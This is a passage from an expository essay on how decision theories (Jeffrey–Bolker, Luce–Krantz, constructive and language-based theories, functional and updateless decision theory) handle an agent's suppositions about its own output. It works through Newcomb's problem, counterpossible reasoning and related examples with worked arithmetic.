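| Both boxes, full | 0.005 | 1.001 | 0.008 | 0.6671 |
| Both boxes, empty | 0.495 | 0.001 | 0.248 | 0.0020 |

An agent with P thinks it is equally likely to take one box or two, and that the predictor is right 99% of the time. An agent with P′ is about 74% sure that it will take one box, and thinks the predictor is right 99.7% of the time about one-boxers and 97.1% of the time about two-boxers. Both agents rank every proposition the same way, so we can't tell them apart by their preferences. Jeffrey–Bolker theory includes beliefs about one's own choice, which Savage's theorem leaves out entirely, but it doesn't determine them uniquely.

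Broome reports Bolker and Jeffrey's explanation that other theories get their unique probabilities from preferences over gambles that may be causally impossible. If we leave out impossible gambles, we lose the information that preferences over them would provide.

There are two known ways to recover uniqueness. If desirability has no upper or lower limit, c·U(X) + d stays positive only when c is 0, which makes P unique. But Broome cannot say what is special about such preferences, and a problem with at most $1,001,000 at stake doesn't produce them. The other way, which one of the post's authors mentions, is to ask the agent directly which propositions it finds more probable, but this no longer derives beliefs from preferences alone.

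### An option with probability zero

The more serious difficulty arises when the agent is certain what A returns. If the agent is certain that A returns one-box, then P(two-box) = 0 and the desirability of two-boxing is 0/0.

| P(two-box) | v(two-box) | U(two-box) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5,500 | $11,000 |
| 0.01 | 110 | $11,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.011 | $11,000 |
| 0 | 0 | undefined |

Bolker's axioms don't allow propositions with probability zero in the algebra. If the agent preferred X to Y and P(Y) were 0, then "X or Y" would be exactly as desirable as X, which averaging forbids. Bolker answered that a person can leave such propositions out. This is harmless for a coin landing on its edge, but if the agent leaves out two-boxing, "A returns one-box" becomes the same proposition as T, and there is only one option to rank.

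One reader of the post suggested skipping Bolker's theorem and adopting the averaging formula for U as an axiom, alongside the axioms of probability. Two-boxing could then stay in the algebra with probability zero. But the formula would always multiply its desirability by zero, so the axiom would allow that desirability to be any number, including $11,000 and $1,001,000.

An agent that became certain of its choice by comparing its options has already chosen and has nothing left to compare. But an agent can also learn its output some other way, for example from someone who has already run its code. That agent may still want to know whether one-boxing is a good idea, and the theory does not rank one-boxing against two-boxing.

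Assuming that the agent is never quite certain what it will do doesn't help much either. Suppose the agent knows that A returns one-box but allows a one-in-a-million chance that a cosmic ray makes the machine take both boxes. If the predictor modeled A and not the ray, the box is still full with probability 0.99 when the ray strikes. Two-boxing is then worth 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000, which is $1,000 more than one-boxing. The same theory that favored one box by $979,000 now favors two, because the agent thinks two-boxing can happen only by accident. The agent wanted to know what would happen if A returned something else, but A still returns one-box when the ray strikes.

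A further problem arises if A's code is fixed. When propositions are sets of possible worlds and A returns one-box, "A returns two-box" is true in no world. It is therefore F, and the theory excludes it even if the agent has not finished the calculation and thinks both outputs possible. Austerity would keep the proposition because the agent thinks it possible. To keep it, we would have to build the algebra from sentences the agent has not yet refuted, which requires a theory of uncertainty about one's own algorithm.

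### Can an austere agent do without counterfactuals?

A reader of *Subjective Naturalism* said that austerity has a "weird relationship with counterfactuals". One of the post's authors agreed but considered this a feature. A strict version of austerity rules out asking what would have happened if the agent had done something it was certain not to do, but the author thinks many such questions are really about the future.

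In the author's example, an agent repeatedly chooses between two rooms, one containing $100 and the other empty. After each choice, it learns what was in both rooms. The useful content of "I should have entered room B" may just be that rooms like B are worth entering next time, even though the sentence sounds like a claim about an alternative past. The author admits that not every counterfactual can be reinterpreted this way.

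Newcomb's problem seems to be one of the exceptions. Suppose an agent plays it repeatedly, always takes one box, and looks inside both afterwards. It usually finds $1,000,000 in the box it took and $1,000 in the other. If it learns as it did from the rooms, it will conclude that it should have taken both and should do so next time. A good predictor will foresee this and leave the million-dollar box empty. If the agent instead looks at how much two-boxers have earned, it will find that they averaged $11,000 and will keep taking one box. The difference between these lessons doesn't matter in the rooms example, because the rooms' contents don't depend on a forecast of the agent's choice. To pick the right lesson in Newcomb's problem, the agent must already know whether to hold the box's contents fixed, which was the original question about the counterfactual.

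An agent certain that A always returns one-box has an additional problem. It expects never to take both boxes in a future round, so it could apply the lesson only to other agents.

The author also replied that causal theories like Joyce's and Bradley's fit into the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, and so allow some counterfactuals, though some versions may violate a strong form of austerity. These theories could assign a value to an option the agent is certain not to take, based on what would be true if the agent took it. But this requires at least one world in which the agent takes the option, and no such world exists if the option contradicts mathematics.

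### Acts that cover only some states

Luce and Krantz (1971), in *Conditional expected utility*, kept Savage's states and consequences but let an act be a function on only some of the states. Someone who decides to fly cannot have a car crash on the way, so the act of flying doesn't need to assign anything to states with a car crash. If an act f covers the event E, its expected utility is

U(f) = (1/P(E)) · Σ P(s)·u(f(s)), summed over the states s in E.

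This approach seems well suited to own-output states. One-boxing covers only the two states in which A returns one-box, and two-boxing covers only the other two, so neither act is paired with a state that contradicts it. With the probabilities used above, the formula again gives $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. Constant acts also cause no problem, because "get $1,000,000" only has to cover states where the agent can get $1,000,000.

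Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, objects that E is just the event that the agent performs the act. P(E) is therefore a hidden probability for the agent's own choice, and Spohn rejects such probabilities. He concludes that only functions on all the states can be available acts. He adds that Luce and Krantz's theorem depends on strong assumptions, which imply that every partial act is a piece of some act covering all the states.

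Spohn proposes reading a partial act as an ordinary act that the agent considers while supposing that it has learned E. This makes sense if E is "it is raining". But if E is "A returns one-box", the agent has to consider taking both boxes after learning that A returns one-box, which is again a contradiction. Spohn would reject own-output states anyway, since he requires the states to be independent of the acts.

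If we reject Spohn's reading and keep only coherent acts, the theory becomes Jeffrey's. The only coherent act on all four own-output states is "do whatever A returns", and its restrictions to events correspond to the 15 propositions. Spohn proves that Luce and Krantz's model reduces to Jeffrey's whenever acts that cover the same event have the same utility. That condition holds here because coherent acts that cover the same event are identical. The theory also has the zero-probability problem, because a partial act must cover an event with positive probability. Chai, Li, Wakker and colleagues (2015) connect Luce's model with Savage's and hold that most models of uncertainty can be embedded in Savage's. An embedding that kept the own-output states would have to fill in the cells that Luce and Krantz left blank.

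Spohn prefers a model by Peter Fishburn, in which each available act has its own probability distribution over consequences. The distribution for two-boxing gives $1,000 a probability of 0.99 and $1,001,000 a probability of 0.01. This holds even for an agent certain to take one box, because the model never divides by the probability of an act. Spohn thinks it is much harder to derive a whole family of probability functions from preferences than to derive one. Balch and Fishburn managed it only by assuming some probabilities rather than deriving them all from preferences. Fishburn's model can therefore represent what an agent thinks two-boxing would yield, but it doesn't help an agent that doesn't know.

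### Acts as programs

In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021) model an agent that ranks short programs, such as "if the price is below $600, buy 100 shares, else do nothing". They don't assume a set of states or consequences in advance. A program combines *tests*, which are statements about the world, with basic actions. The agent also has a *theory*, a set of statements it takes for granted. If its preferences are complete and satisfy one axiom, cancellation, it acts as if it maximized expected utility over some states and outcomes. The states can be the complete lists of test results that are consistent with its theory.

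The cancellation axiom concerns two lists of programs, whose programs are paired one to one. Suppose that in each state, the two lists call for the same basic actions, each the same number of times. Then the agent cannot weakly prefer every program on one list to its partner on the other and strictly prefer at least one. The axiom implies transitivity and a version of the sure-thing principle.

The approach allows for agents that don't notice when two descriptions are equivalent. In a study that Blume and colleagues discuss, 18% of people preferred radiation to surgery when they read how many patients survived each treatment, and 44% did when they read how many died, though the figures were equivalent. Blume and colleagues represent the two descriptions as different tests, which an agent may fail to connect. An agent could similarly fail to connect "this is the code" with "this code returns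 one-box". Blume and colleagues even allow states that violate logic, as Lipman does.

For Newcomb's problem, let the tests be "A returns one-box" and "the box is full", and let the basic actions be taking one box and taking both. The two tests give four states, so there are 2⁴ = 16 programs that differ from one another in at least one state. The agent doesn't have to rank all of them. If its theory includes "A returns one-box", that rules out the two states in which A returns two-box, but the agent can still rank "take one box" against "take both boxes". Unlike in Jeffrey–Bolker theory, certainty about what A returns therefore doesn't remove an option.

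The contradiction is still there, though the formalism doesn't show it. "Take both boxes" has an outcome in the state "A returns one-box, full". A theory made up of tests can't rule this out, because tests don't describe what programs do. The outcome is whatever the representation needs to fit the agent's preferences, so the agent must already have an opinion about it. If we specify outcomes in dollars instead, each amount becomes a basic action in Blume and colleagues' framework, and the agent may again face programs like "if A returns one-box, get $1,001,000".

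An agent that ranks fewer programs also reveals less about its beliefs. In one of their examples, an agent prefers action a to action b and ranks the four programs built from a, b and one test t. Its preferences are consistent with any probability for t above 1/2. An agent that ranks only "take one box" and "take both boxes" reveals nothing about how likely it thinks the box is to be full.

### Moving to the closest state

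Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021), in *Language-based Decisions*, describe the actions themselves in words. The action do(φ) makes the statement φ true, as in "make the minimum wage $15", but leaves open what else changes. Two people can therefore agree on what the action is and disagree about whether businesses will close. To settle what else changes, Bjorndahl and Halpern have do(φ) take each state to the closest state in which φ is true, an idea from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's account of counterfactuals. Outcomes are states, and the agent's preferences determine which states count as closest.

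In the state "A returns one-box, full", do(A returns two-box) leads either to "A returns two-box, full", where the agent gets $1,001,000, or to "A returns two-box, empty", where it gets $1,000. Both outcomes are consistent, since A's output changes along with the payoff. We can tell which outcome the agent has in mind from its preferences conditional on starting in "A returns one-box, full". If it is indifferent between do(A returns two-box) and do(A returns two-box, and the box is full), but not between do(A returns two-box) and do(A returns two-box, and the box is empty), it holds the contents fixed. An agent that holds the predictor's accuracy fixed will show the opposite pattern. None of the other theories so far can express this disagreement as a difference in preferences.

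To get this result, however, Bjorndahl and Halpern need a do-action for every complete description of the world and for every pair of such descriptions joined by "or". With four states, there are 4 + 6 = 10 such actions, plus do(true), which does nothing. An agent that can choose a different action in each state has 11⁴ = 14,641 programs to rank, compared with Savage's 256 acts. Some of these programs make A return two-box while also filling the box, which no agent in Newcomb's problem can do.

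The new states are also consistent only because the language treats "A returns one-box" as a basic statement, like "it is raining". Bjorndahl and Halpern leave out actions like do(false), since no state makes a contradiction true. If the language contained A's code and enough arithmetic to run it, and A returned one-box, "A returns two-box" would be a contradiction too. There would be no closest state in which it was true, so the agent would have to leave out do(A returns two-box) as well.

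## How functional decision theory supposes a different output

An agent that refuses to suppose anything contradictory can't compare A's actual output with any other. Under functional decision theory, the agent makes the contradictory supposition anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares want an agent to treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, ask what would happen if that function returned each of the options, and pick the best. Even if A in fact returns one-box, the agent has to ask what would happen if A returned two-box.

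### Imaging on the output

Kocurek presents the theory as causal decision theory with one change. Let δ be a function that scores the options, so that the algorithm returns whichever option scores highest. The value of an option a is then

Σₛ P(s ‖ argmaxₓ δ(x) = a)·u(a, s),

where "argmaxₓ δ(x) = a" means that a is the algorithm's best-rated option. The causal formula images on "the agent chooses a", which describes a physical event. This formula images on a statement about a function, which for our algorithm is just "A returns a".

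In Newcomb's problem, Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the forecast depends on what A returns. With a 99% predictor, the two suppositions give the own-output states these probabilities:

| | A returns one-box, full | A returns one-box, empty | A returns two-box, full | A returns two-box, empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppose A returns one-box | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Suppose A returns two-box | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
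| Payoff | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. The evidential formula gives the same values, but the functional formula never divides by the probability of an option, so two-boxing is still worth $11,000 to an agent that is certain A returns one-box. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the objection that such an agent is also 99% sure the box is full, and so should take both boxes. They answer that the agent would take both only if A returned two-box, and the predictor would then probably have left the box empty.

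The theory also handles options that the agent expects to take only by accident. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, an agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will reverse its choice, in which case it will need a $1,000 hospital check-up. If an evidential agent is convinced that it takes the $1 unless a ray strikes, it treats taking the $100 as evidence of a strike. It therefore values that option at −$900, the $100 minus the check-up, and takes the $1. A functional agent supposes that its algorithm returns "$100". This supposition doesn't make a strike any more likely, so the agent values the option at almost $100.

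The two theories can disagree even when the agent is unsure what it will do. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Levinstein and Soares, discusses an example called *XOR blackmail*. Your house may have termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor sends you a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if either you have no termites and will pay, or you have termites and won't pay. Given that the letter has arrived, paying means that you have no termites, so an evidential agent compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000 and pays. But whether you have termites doesn't depend on what your algorithm returns. Suppose the chance of termites is 10%. If your algorithm returns "pay", you lose $1,000,000 in that 10% of cases and $1,000 in the other 90%, an average of $100,900. If it returns "refuse", you lose $100,000 on average, so a functional agent refuses.

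In the copy's prisoner's dilemma, both players' choices depend on A, so a functional agent compares $1,000,000 for mutual cooperation with $1,000 for mutual defection, and cooperates. It can also cooperate with an imperfect copy. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* describes an opponent that does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. With our payoffs, cooperating with this opponent is worth 0.8 × $1,000,000 = $800,000, and defecting is worth 0.8 × $1,000 + 0.2 × $1,001,000 = $201,000.

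These results require more than a correlation. Levinstein and Soares imagine a predictor that uses only eye color, because 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. A blue-eyed agent that follows functional decision theory and knows this will take both boxes, since the prediction would have been the same whatever its algorithm returned.

### One supposition for each output

The functional formula seems to need the same impossible payoffs as Savage's table, since u(a, s) includes what two-boxing yields in states where A returns one-box. But those payoffs drop out. Imaging on a statement gives that statement probability 1, so once the agent supposes that A returns a, every state that records a different output has probability 0. Split the sum into two parts:

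Σₛ P(s ‖ A returns a)·u(a, s) = [sum over states where A returns a] + [sum over all other states].

The second part is zero whatever payoffs we write there. In the states that remain, a leads to the one consequence that the state allows. Call this consequence c(s). The value of a is therefore

Σₛ P(s ‖ A returns a)·u(c(s)).

The only coherent act is the function c, "do whatever A returns". Savage's agent compares different acts under the same probabilities, but a functional agent evaluates only c and changes the probabilities.

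A functional agent with two outputs needs only two suppositions, one true and one impossible, rather than a ranking of 255 counterpossible acts. An agent with n outputs needs n suppositions, of which n − 1 are impossible. Splitting the states more finely increases the number of Savage's acts but not the number of suppositions.

However, Savage can derive the agent's probabilities from its ranking of acts, whereas the functional formula takes both rows of probabilities as given. The impossibility is now in the second row instead of the acts, and anyone using the formula has to explain why the box would probably be empty if A returned two-box.

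### Does causal decision theory suppose impossible things too?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that their rivals also rely on impossible suppositions. Suppose Carl, a causal decision theorist, plays against a perfect predictor, takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. He will say that if he had taken only the opaque box, he would have left with nothing, since it was empty. In that scenario, a perfect predictor has made a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336.

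Levinstein and Soares describe a case, which they credit to Ahmed, where such a supposition could get you killed. Death tells you that he is coming for you tomorrow. You can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo for free, and you survive only if Death has gone to the other city. He has already predicted your choice, and he never gets such predictions wrong. For $1, you can buy a truly random coin, and Death can't predict how it will land. Survival is worth $1,000 to you. A causal decision theorist who thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city values each city at $500 and the coin at $499, so she doesn't buy the coin and she dies. A functional agent supposes first that its algorithm returns "Damascus" and then that it returns "Aleppo". It finds Death there in both cases and values each city at $0, so it buys the coin.

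Soares goes further in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, an email exchange on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which developed functional decision theory. He says that every deterministic algorithm has to imagine impossibilities when it compares its options, and he thinks this is how decisions have any effect. A programmer writes the algorithm so that returning a worse option would be contradictory. On this view, the two theories differ only about which impossibilities to imagine.

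The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects the charge in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He says that when we ask what would happen if you took one box, we are considering a scenario in which your decision function outputs one-boxing, not one in which it outputs two-boxing and you one-box anyway. He adds that David Lewis's, Joyce's and Skyrms's versions of causal decision theory don't use impossible propositions to evaluate ordinary options.

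Whether Schwarz is right depends on what we stipulate. If the agent's code is fixed and the machine always does what A returns, then the agent can't take one box unless A returns one-box. So if A returns two-box, Schwarz's scenario is mathematically impossible too. But a causal decision theorist can drop one of these stipulations and suppose that the agent was running a different program, or that a cosmic ray struck the machine. Similarly, a calculator that shows 3159 is broken, and a 99% predictor who leaves the box empty for a one-boxer has made an ordinary mistake. The causal supposition may therefore contradict our description of the problem, but the functional one contradicts arithmetic, so only the functional theory needs an account of counterpossibles.

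### If every counterpossible is true

In the best-known accounts of counterfactuals, by Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if X were so, Y would be so" is true when Y holds in the closest possible worlds where X holds. If X is impossible, there are no such worlds, so the conditional counts as true whatever Y is. This view is called *vacuism*. The philosopher Timothy Williamson defends it because it allows a stronger logic.

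Vacuism makes the functional formula useless. Kocurek's simplest reading of P(s ‖ X) is the probability that s would be so if X were. Suppose the agent is certain that A returns one-box. Then "if A returned two-box, s would be so" is trivially true for every state s, so all four states get probability 1. Adding up their payoffs gives

$1,000,000 + $0 + $1,001,000 + $1,000 = $2,002,000,

which is more than any outcome could pay. If the agent could also leave both boxes behind, that option would be worth $2,002,000 as well. All the outputs that A doesn't return come out alike, and they all look better than the one it does.

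Schwarz reaches a similar result from the way mathematicians argue. They prove that there is no largest prime by supposing that there is one and accepting whatever follows, including a contradiction. If the functional agent reasons like this, it can conclude that if A returned two-box, the opaque box would be empty, that it would contain a million dollars, and that it would contain a round square.

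But people don't treat all impossible suppositions this way. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, compare two claims about Hobbes, who tried to square the circle. It seems true that if he had succeeded, we would have been surprised, but false that sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured. *Two Attempts* has an example from computer science. P = NP would mean, roughly, that any puzzle whose solution is quick to check is also quick to solve. We can work out how internet cryptography would fail if P = NP, and that reasoning would still seem right after someone proved that P ≠ NP.

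*Non-vacuists* conclude that some counterpossibles are false. A functional decision theorist needs more than this. The theory also has to say which of two particular counterpossibles is true:

- If A returned two-box, the box would be empty.
- If A returned two-box, the box would still be full.

Kocurek groups the available accounts into three families. To compare them, suppose A actually returns one-box, the predictor forecast this by running a copy of A, and the box is full.

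### Closeness among impossible worlds

One family of accounts keeps Stalnaker and Lewis's idea of looking at the closest worlds, but adds impossible worlds. "If A returned two-box, the box would be empty" is then true if the box is empty in the closest worlds where A returns two-box, even though those worlds are impossible. Daniel Nolan proposed a version of this in 1997 and added the condition that any possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one.

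At least two impossible worlds could be the closest. In one, A returns two-box but the forecast and the box's contents are as they actually are, so the agent gets $1,001,000. In the other, the copy of A also returns two-box, so the predictor forecasts two-boxing and the agent gets $1,000. The first world shares more of our world's history, but the second keeps the agreement between A and the predictor's copy of it. Nolan's condition doesn't rank one above the other, because both are impossible.

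Nolan's condition also causes a problem if we carelessly word the supposition as "the agent's algorithm returns two-box" instead of "A returns two-box." The first is true in possible worlds where the agent runs a different program that returns two-box, and the condition makes these worlds closer than any in which A itself returns two-box. Yudkowsky and Soares want to hold fixed that the agent runs A, so, as Kocurek notes, they have to reject the condition for suppositions like the first.

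Huang and Wen divide impossible worlds into two kinds. Some break a metaphysical necessity but still obey classical logic, such as a world where gold has atomic number 50. We can reason normally about these worlds and conclude, for example, that gold would still be a metal. In the others, logic can fail, so "P" can be true while "P or Q" is false. The distinction matters to an agent that supposes that A returns two-box, because the agent still has to work out what it would be paid. In a world where logic can fail, "the agent takes both boxes" and "the opaque box is empty" could both be true without the agent getting $1,000.

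Huang and Wen's examples are about what gold and water are made of, so a modeler has to decide how to treat false arithmetic. If only classical logic must hold, "A returns two-box" can be true in a world that obeys logic but breaks some law of arithmetic, and the agent can still reason about that world. But this doesn't settle whether the box is empty, because the selection function in their models, which picks the worlds that matter for each supposition, can pick either of our two worlds. It has to pick worlds where the supposition is true, and in their stronger system it has to pick at least one, so that impossible suppositions don't make everything true.

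### Graphs with mathematical nodes

Yudkowsky and Soares use a different method, adapted from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. Pearl represents a situation as a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show what influences what. To find out what would happen if a variable had some value, we cut the arrows leading into it, set it to that value, and recompute everything downstream, leaving the other variables unchanged.

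A functional agent's graph also has a node for the output of A, with arrows to the agent's act and to the forecast. Another arrow runs from the forecast to the box, and a separate node represents whether the predictor makes an error. Setting A's output to two-box changes the act and the forecast but leaves the chance of an error at 1%, so the box is empty with probability 0.99. If we delete the arrow from A to the forecast, as we should for the predictor that looks at eye color, the contents stay the same whatever A outputs, so two-boxing is better.

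Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operator that takes any mathematical statement and returns the probabilities that would hold if it were true. They don't know how to define one, so they require the graph as an input, just as causal decision theory requires a causal graph. The agent's model includes a node for the output of the procedure that is using the model. This self-reference is possible because a program can contain a description of itself, and the agent can include the node without knowing its value.

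This method doesn't run into a contradiction because the graph leaves out the steps by which A arrives at "one-box". If we add them, we also have to decide which node the forecast depends on. The copy of A goes through the same steps as A, so we could draw one arrow from the steps to A's output and another from the steps to the copy's output. Setting A's output to two-box then wouldn't change the copy's output or the forecast, and the agent would take both boxes. To get the result they want, functional decision theorists have to treat the two outputs as a single node. That is reasonable for exact copies, since they compute the same function, but theorists have to choose this graph before they do the calculation, so the choice can't be a result of it.

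Supposing a different output is harder when the programs differ. *Two Attempts* asks how an agent would recognize its own algorithm in another programming language or in deliberately obscure code, and what should happen to programs that correlate with A without referring to it. Levinstein and Soares admit that they need a measure of similarity between algorithms, because the output of a decent but imperfect model of the agent should also change when the agent's output does.

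Schwarz raises a related problem about how far the change should spread. Suppose A returns one answer in Newcomb's problem and another in some unrelated problem. If we suppose a different answer in the first, we may not be able to hold the second fixed. The agent may then choose an act because a different act would be useful somewhere else. Supposing a different output can also mean supposing a different past. In one of Schwarz's examples, you are deciding whether to have children, which you know would make you miserable. Your father probably faced the same choice and used the same theory. If the theory recommended having no children, you might never have existed, and you would rather be miserable than not exist. So the theory tells you to have children, even though you already exist.

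### Changing what the words mean

In 2021, Kocurek and Ethan Jerzak proposed an account that doesn't use impossible worlds. On their view, when we suppose something impossible, we consider a different way of using our words. "6288 + 1048 = 7337" is false, but it would be true if "+" stood for a slightly different function. To evaluate a counterpossible, we look at pairs of an interpretation and a possible world that make the if-clause true, and check whether the then-clause is true there too. Kocurek reports that for a simple language of counterfactuals this produces the same logic as impossible worlds, although the two approaches differ in richer languages.

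Let A* be a program just like A except that it returns two-box. If we use the name "A" for A*, then "A returns two-box" is true, and no mathematics has changed. We still have to choose a world to go with this interpretation. In one possible world, the agent and the predictor both run A*, so the box is empty. In another, the agent runs A* while the predictor still runs the original program, so the box is full.

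This account gives a reason to choose the first world. Our description of the problem included the sentence "the agent and the predictor both run A". If "A" names A*, that sentence is true in the first world and false in the second. If we hold fixed the sentences that describe how the problem works, the forecast changes with A. But we could instead hold fixed "the box is full", which would rule out the first world. And if the predictor works from a page of notes about the agent's habits, the description doesn't include the claim that it runs A, so changing what "A" means doesn't affect the notes. Kocurek accepts that context determines which interpretations are reasonable, and that this is not yet a complete theory.

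### Do the probabilities still add up?

The functional formula requires P(s ‖ A returns two-box) to be a probability function, and Schwarz doubts that it can be. After supposing that A returns two-box, the agent is presumably still certain of basic mathematics, such as the Peano axioms for the whole numbers. But these axioms, together with A's code, imply that A returns one-box. A probability function that gives the axioms and the code probability 1 must also give probability 1 to everything they imply, yet this one gives "A returns one-box" probability 0. William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* mentions the same worry. If the agent gives up the axioms instead, it might no longer be sure that 0 and 1 are different numbers, and Schwarz thinks it would then be unclear what else the agent would believe.

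Kocurek states the objection in its simplest form by having the agent suppose an outright contradiction, "X and not X". P* denotes the agent's probabilities under this supposition.

1. The supposition is certain, so P*(X and not X) = 1.
2. A conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts, so P*(X) = 1 and P*(not X) = 1.
3. But the axioms of probability require that P*(not X) = 1 − P*(X) = 0.

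Kocurek replies that "not" changes its meaning between the second and third steps. Theorists state the axioms with their own classical "not", so "not X" covers exactly the cases that X leaves out. In the second step, "not X" is a sentence in the agent's language, and an agent entertaining a contradiction isn't using "not" classically.

We can check this with a single point z at which the agent's sentences "X" and "not X" are both true. If z has probability 1, the set of points where "X" is true has probability 1, and its complement, the set where "X" isn't true, has probability 0, as the axioms require. The set where "not X" is true also has probability 1, but it isn't the complement of the set where "X" is true, so the axioms don't require their probabilities to sum to 1.

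The same method answers Schwarz's version. Let the Peano axioms, the description of A's code and "A returns two-box" all be true at z, and let "A returns one-box" be false there. Mathematical implication then no longer always preserves truth among the agent's sentences, but the probabilities of the sets of points are still additive.

So imaging on the impossible need not break the axioms of probability, but the agent can no longer draw every conclusion that follows from what it is certain of. It must not infer that A returns one-box, but it must still infer that an empty box and $1,000 make $1,000. The agent can't tell from Kocurek's distinction which inferences are safe. It can tell from the graph, but only because the graph leaves out the arithmetic that would cause trouble.

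The reply also doesn't give functional decision theory a substitute for Savage's theorem. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a theorem by Joyce, which derives expected utility from an agent's preferences and beliefs under various suppositions, applies to their theory as well as to causal decision theory. Schwarz answers that Joyce requires the agent to have coherent probabilities under each supposition and to be certain, when it supposes an act, that it performs that act. The second condition is a separate problem because if your algorithm returned "refuse to pay" in response to blackmail, a good predictor might never blackmail you, and then you would never actually refuse.

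### Finding out which counterpossibles are true

None of these accounts gives an agent a way to discover whether the forecast would change with A. Yudkowsky and Soares call a similar gap perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Pearl showed how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares know of no comparable method for mathematical dependence.

Experiments don't help. We can find out whether a switch controls a light by flipping the switch and watching the light, but we can't flip A's output, because A returns one-box every time we run it on the same input. We could run other programs that return two-box, and they would usually get an empty box. But a causal decision theorist expects that too, and will say it only shows how predictors treat other programs.

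Yudkowsky and Soares think that the difficulty is technical, not philosophical. Mathematicians readily reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, though the supposition may be contradictory. A functional agent doesn't need a theory of every counterpossible, just an answer to questions such as how this predictor's forecast would differ if A returned something else. The comparison with mathematicians is only partly reassuring, because they use such suppositions to find out whether the conjecture is true, and a contradiction is a useful result for them. An agent that has already worked out A's output needs the supposition to yield a specific outcome.

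Kocurek suggests that artificial agents could learn which graphs or measures of closeness earn the most utility in typical problems. In a series of Newcomb problems, a learner that judged each graph by its total winnings would soon settle on one with an arrow from A to the forecast, since agents with that graph usually find a full box. But Schwarz denies that this is the right way to measure success. Among agents whose boxes have the same contents, those without the arrow earn $1,000 more. The learner needs a standard of success before it can learn which counterpossibles to accept, and the two sides disagree about both for the same reason.

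In the meantime, an agent can be unsure. Levinstein and Soares have agents assign probabilities to *dependency hypotheses*, which state what would happen under each output. Let w be the probability that the forecast changes with A, and suppose that otherwise the contents stay the same and the box is full with probability q. Then

- one-boxing is worth 990,000w + 1,000,000q(1 − w), and
- two-boxing is worth 11,000w + (1,000,000q + 1,000)(1 − w).

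One-boxing is better when 979,000w is greater than 1,000(1 − w), so w must be above about 0.1%. With a million dollars at stake, an agent that gives functional decision theorists even a slight chance of being right about the forecast should take one box. If the opaque box could contain only $2,000, one-boxing would be better only when w is above 51%, and the agent would need a much better idea of which counterpossible is true.

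## How updateless decision theory ranks policies

In Newcomb's problem, the agent can't see into the opaque box when it chooses. Suppose instead that the box is transparent and the agent sees a million dollars in it. The assumption that the box would be empty if A returned two-box would then conflict with what the agent sees as well as with arithmetic. *Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), has the agent set its observations aside and choose a policy, a function from each possible observation to an action.

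### Choosing without updating

Dai treats the world as a program that calls the agent's decision algorithm, A, as a subroutine and passes it an input X containing all the agent's memories and sense data. To choose between two outputs, the agent asks what would follow if A returned each of them on input X. Every program that calls A or an equivalent subroutine, such as a predictor's copy of A, would then receive that output.

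The agent usually can't work all this out, so Dai gives it a "mathematical intuition" that supplies probabilities. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes this intuition as a function M and values an output Y by

Σ M(X, Y, E)·U(E), summed over E.

Here E is one way the world programs might run, U(E) is its utility, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability that they would run that way if A returned Y on input X. Dai doesn't explain how M works.

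Dai's example is called *counterfactual mugging*. An agent has $100, and an honest predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for the $100. If the coin lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads.

If the coin lands heads, an agent that updates on this keeps its $100, because it can no longer win the $10,000. An updateless agent still gives tails a probability of 1/2. If the forecast is reliable and A returns "pay", the agent ends up with nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050. If A returns "refuse", it has $100 either way. The updateless agent therefore pays. Paying is worthwhile even with a much less reliable forecast, as long as it raises the chance of a favorable forecast by more than one percentage point.

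Observations still matter to an updateless agent. If a program never calls A with input X and doesn't otherwise depend on what A returns for X, it adds the same amount to the value of every output for X, so the agent can ignore it when choosing that output. In another of Dai's examples, the agent draws balls from an urn with five red and five white ones and is scored on how well it predicts each color. Its best policy is to report the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, such as 4/9 after drawing one red ball. An agent that updated in the usual way would give the same answer.

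Dai's first version picked an output for each input separately, which can go wrong. In an example from LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, a wiki article, someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers it $10 or $20. They also simulate what it would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pay nothing if the choices differ. An agent that expects to choose $10 on the other side will choose $10 on this side too. Dai's revised version ranks whole policies by

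Σ M(π, E)·U(E), summed over E,

where π is a policy. Choosing $20 on both sides is worth $20, choosing $10 on both sides is worth $10, and the other two policies are worth nothing. The agent picks the best policy and then does what it prescribes for the side it has seen.

Choosing a policy is separate from supposing that A has a different output. Soares and Fallenstein show this with two cases of blackmail. In both, a researcher who can predict an agent from its source code may release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher releases it only if confident that the agent will pay. If the researcher reads the agent's current code, an agent that uses causal decision theory to choose policies will refuse to pay, because that policy keeps the researcher from releasing the virus.

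But suppose the researcher uses an earlier copy of the agent's original code. The agent's actions now have no causal effect on that copy's behavior, so a causal decision theorist pays even when choosing a whole policy. To justify refusing, the agent has to suppose that the copy's output would change with its own.

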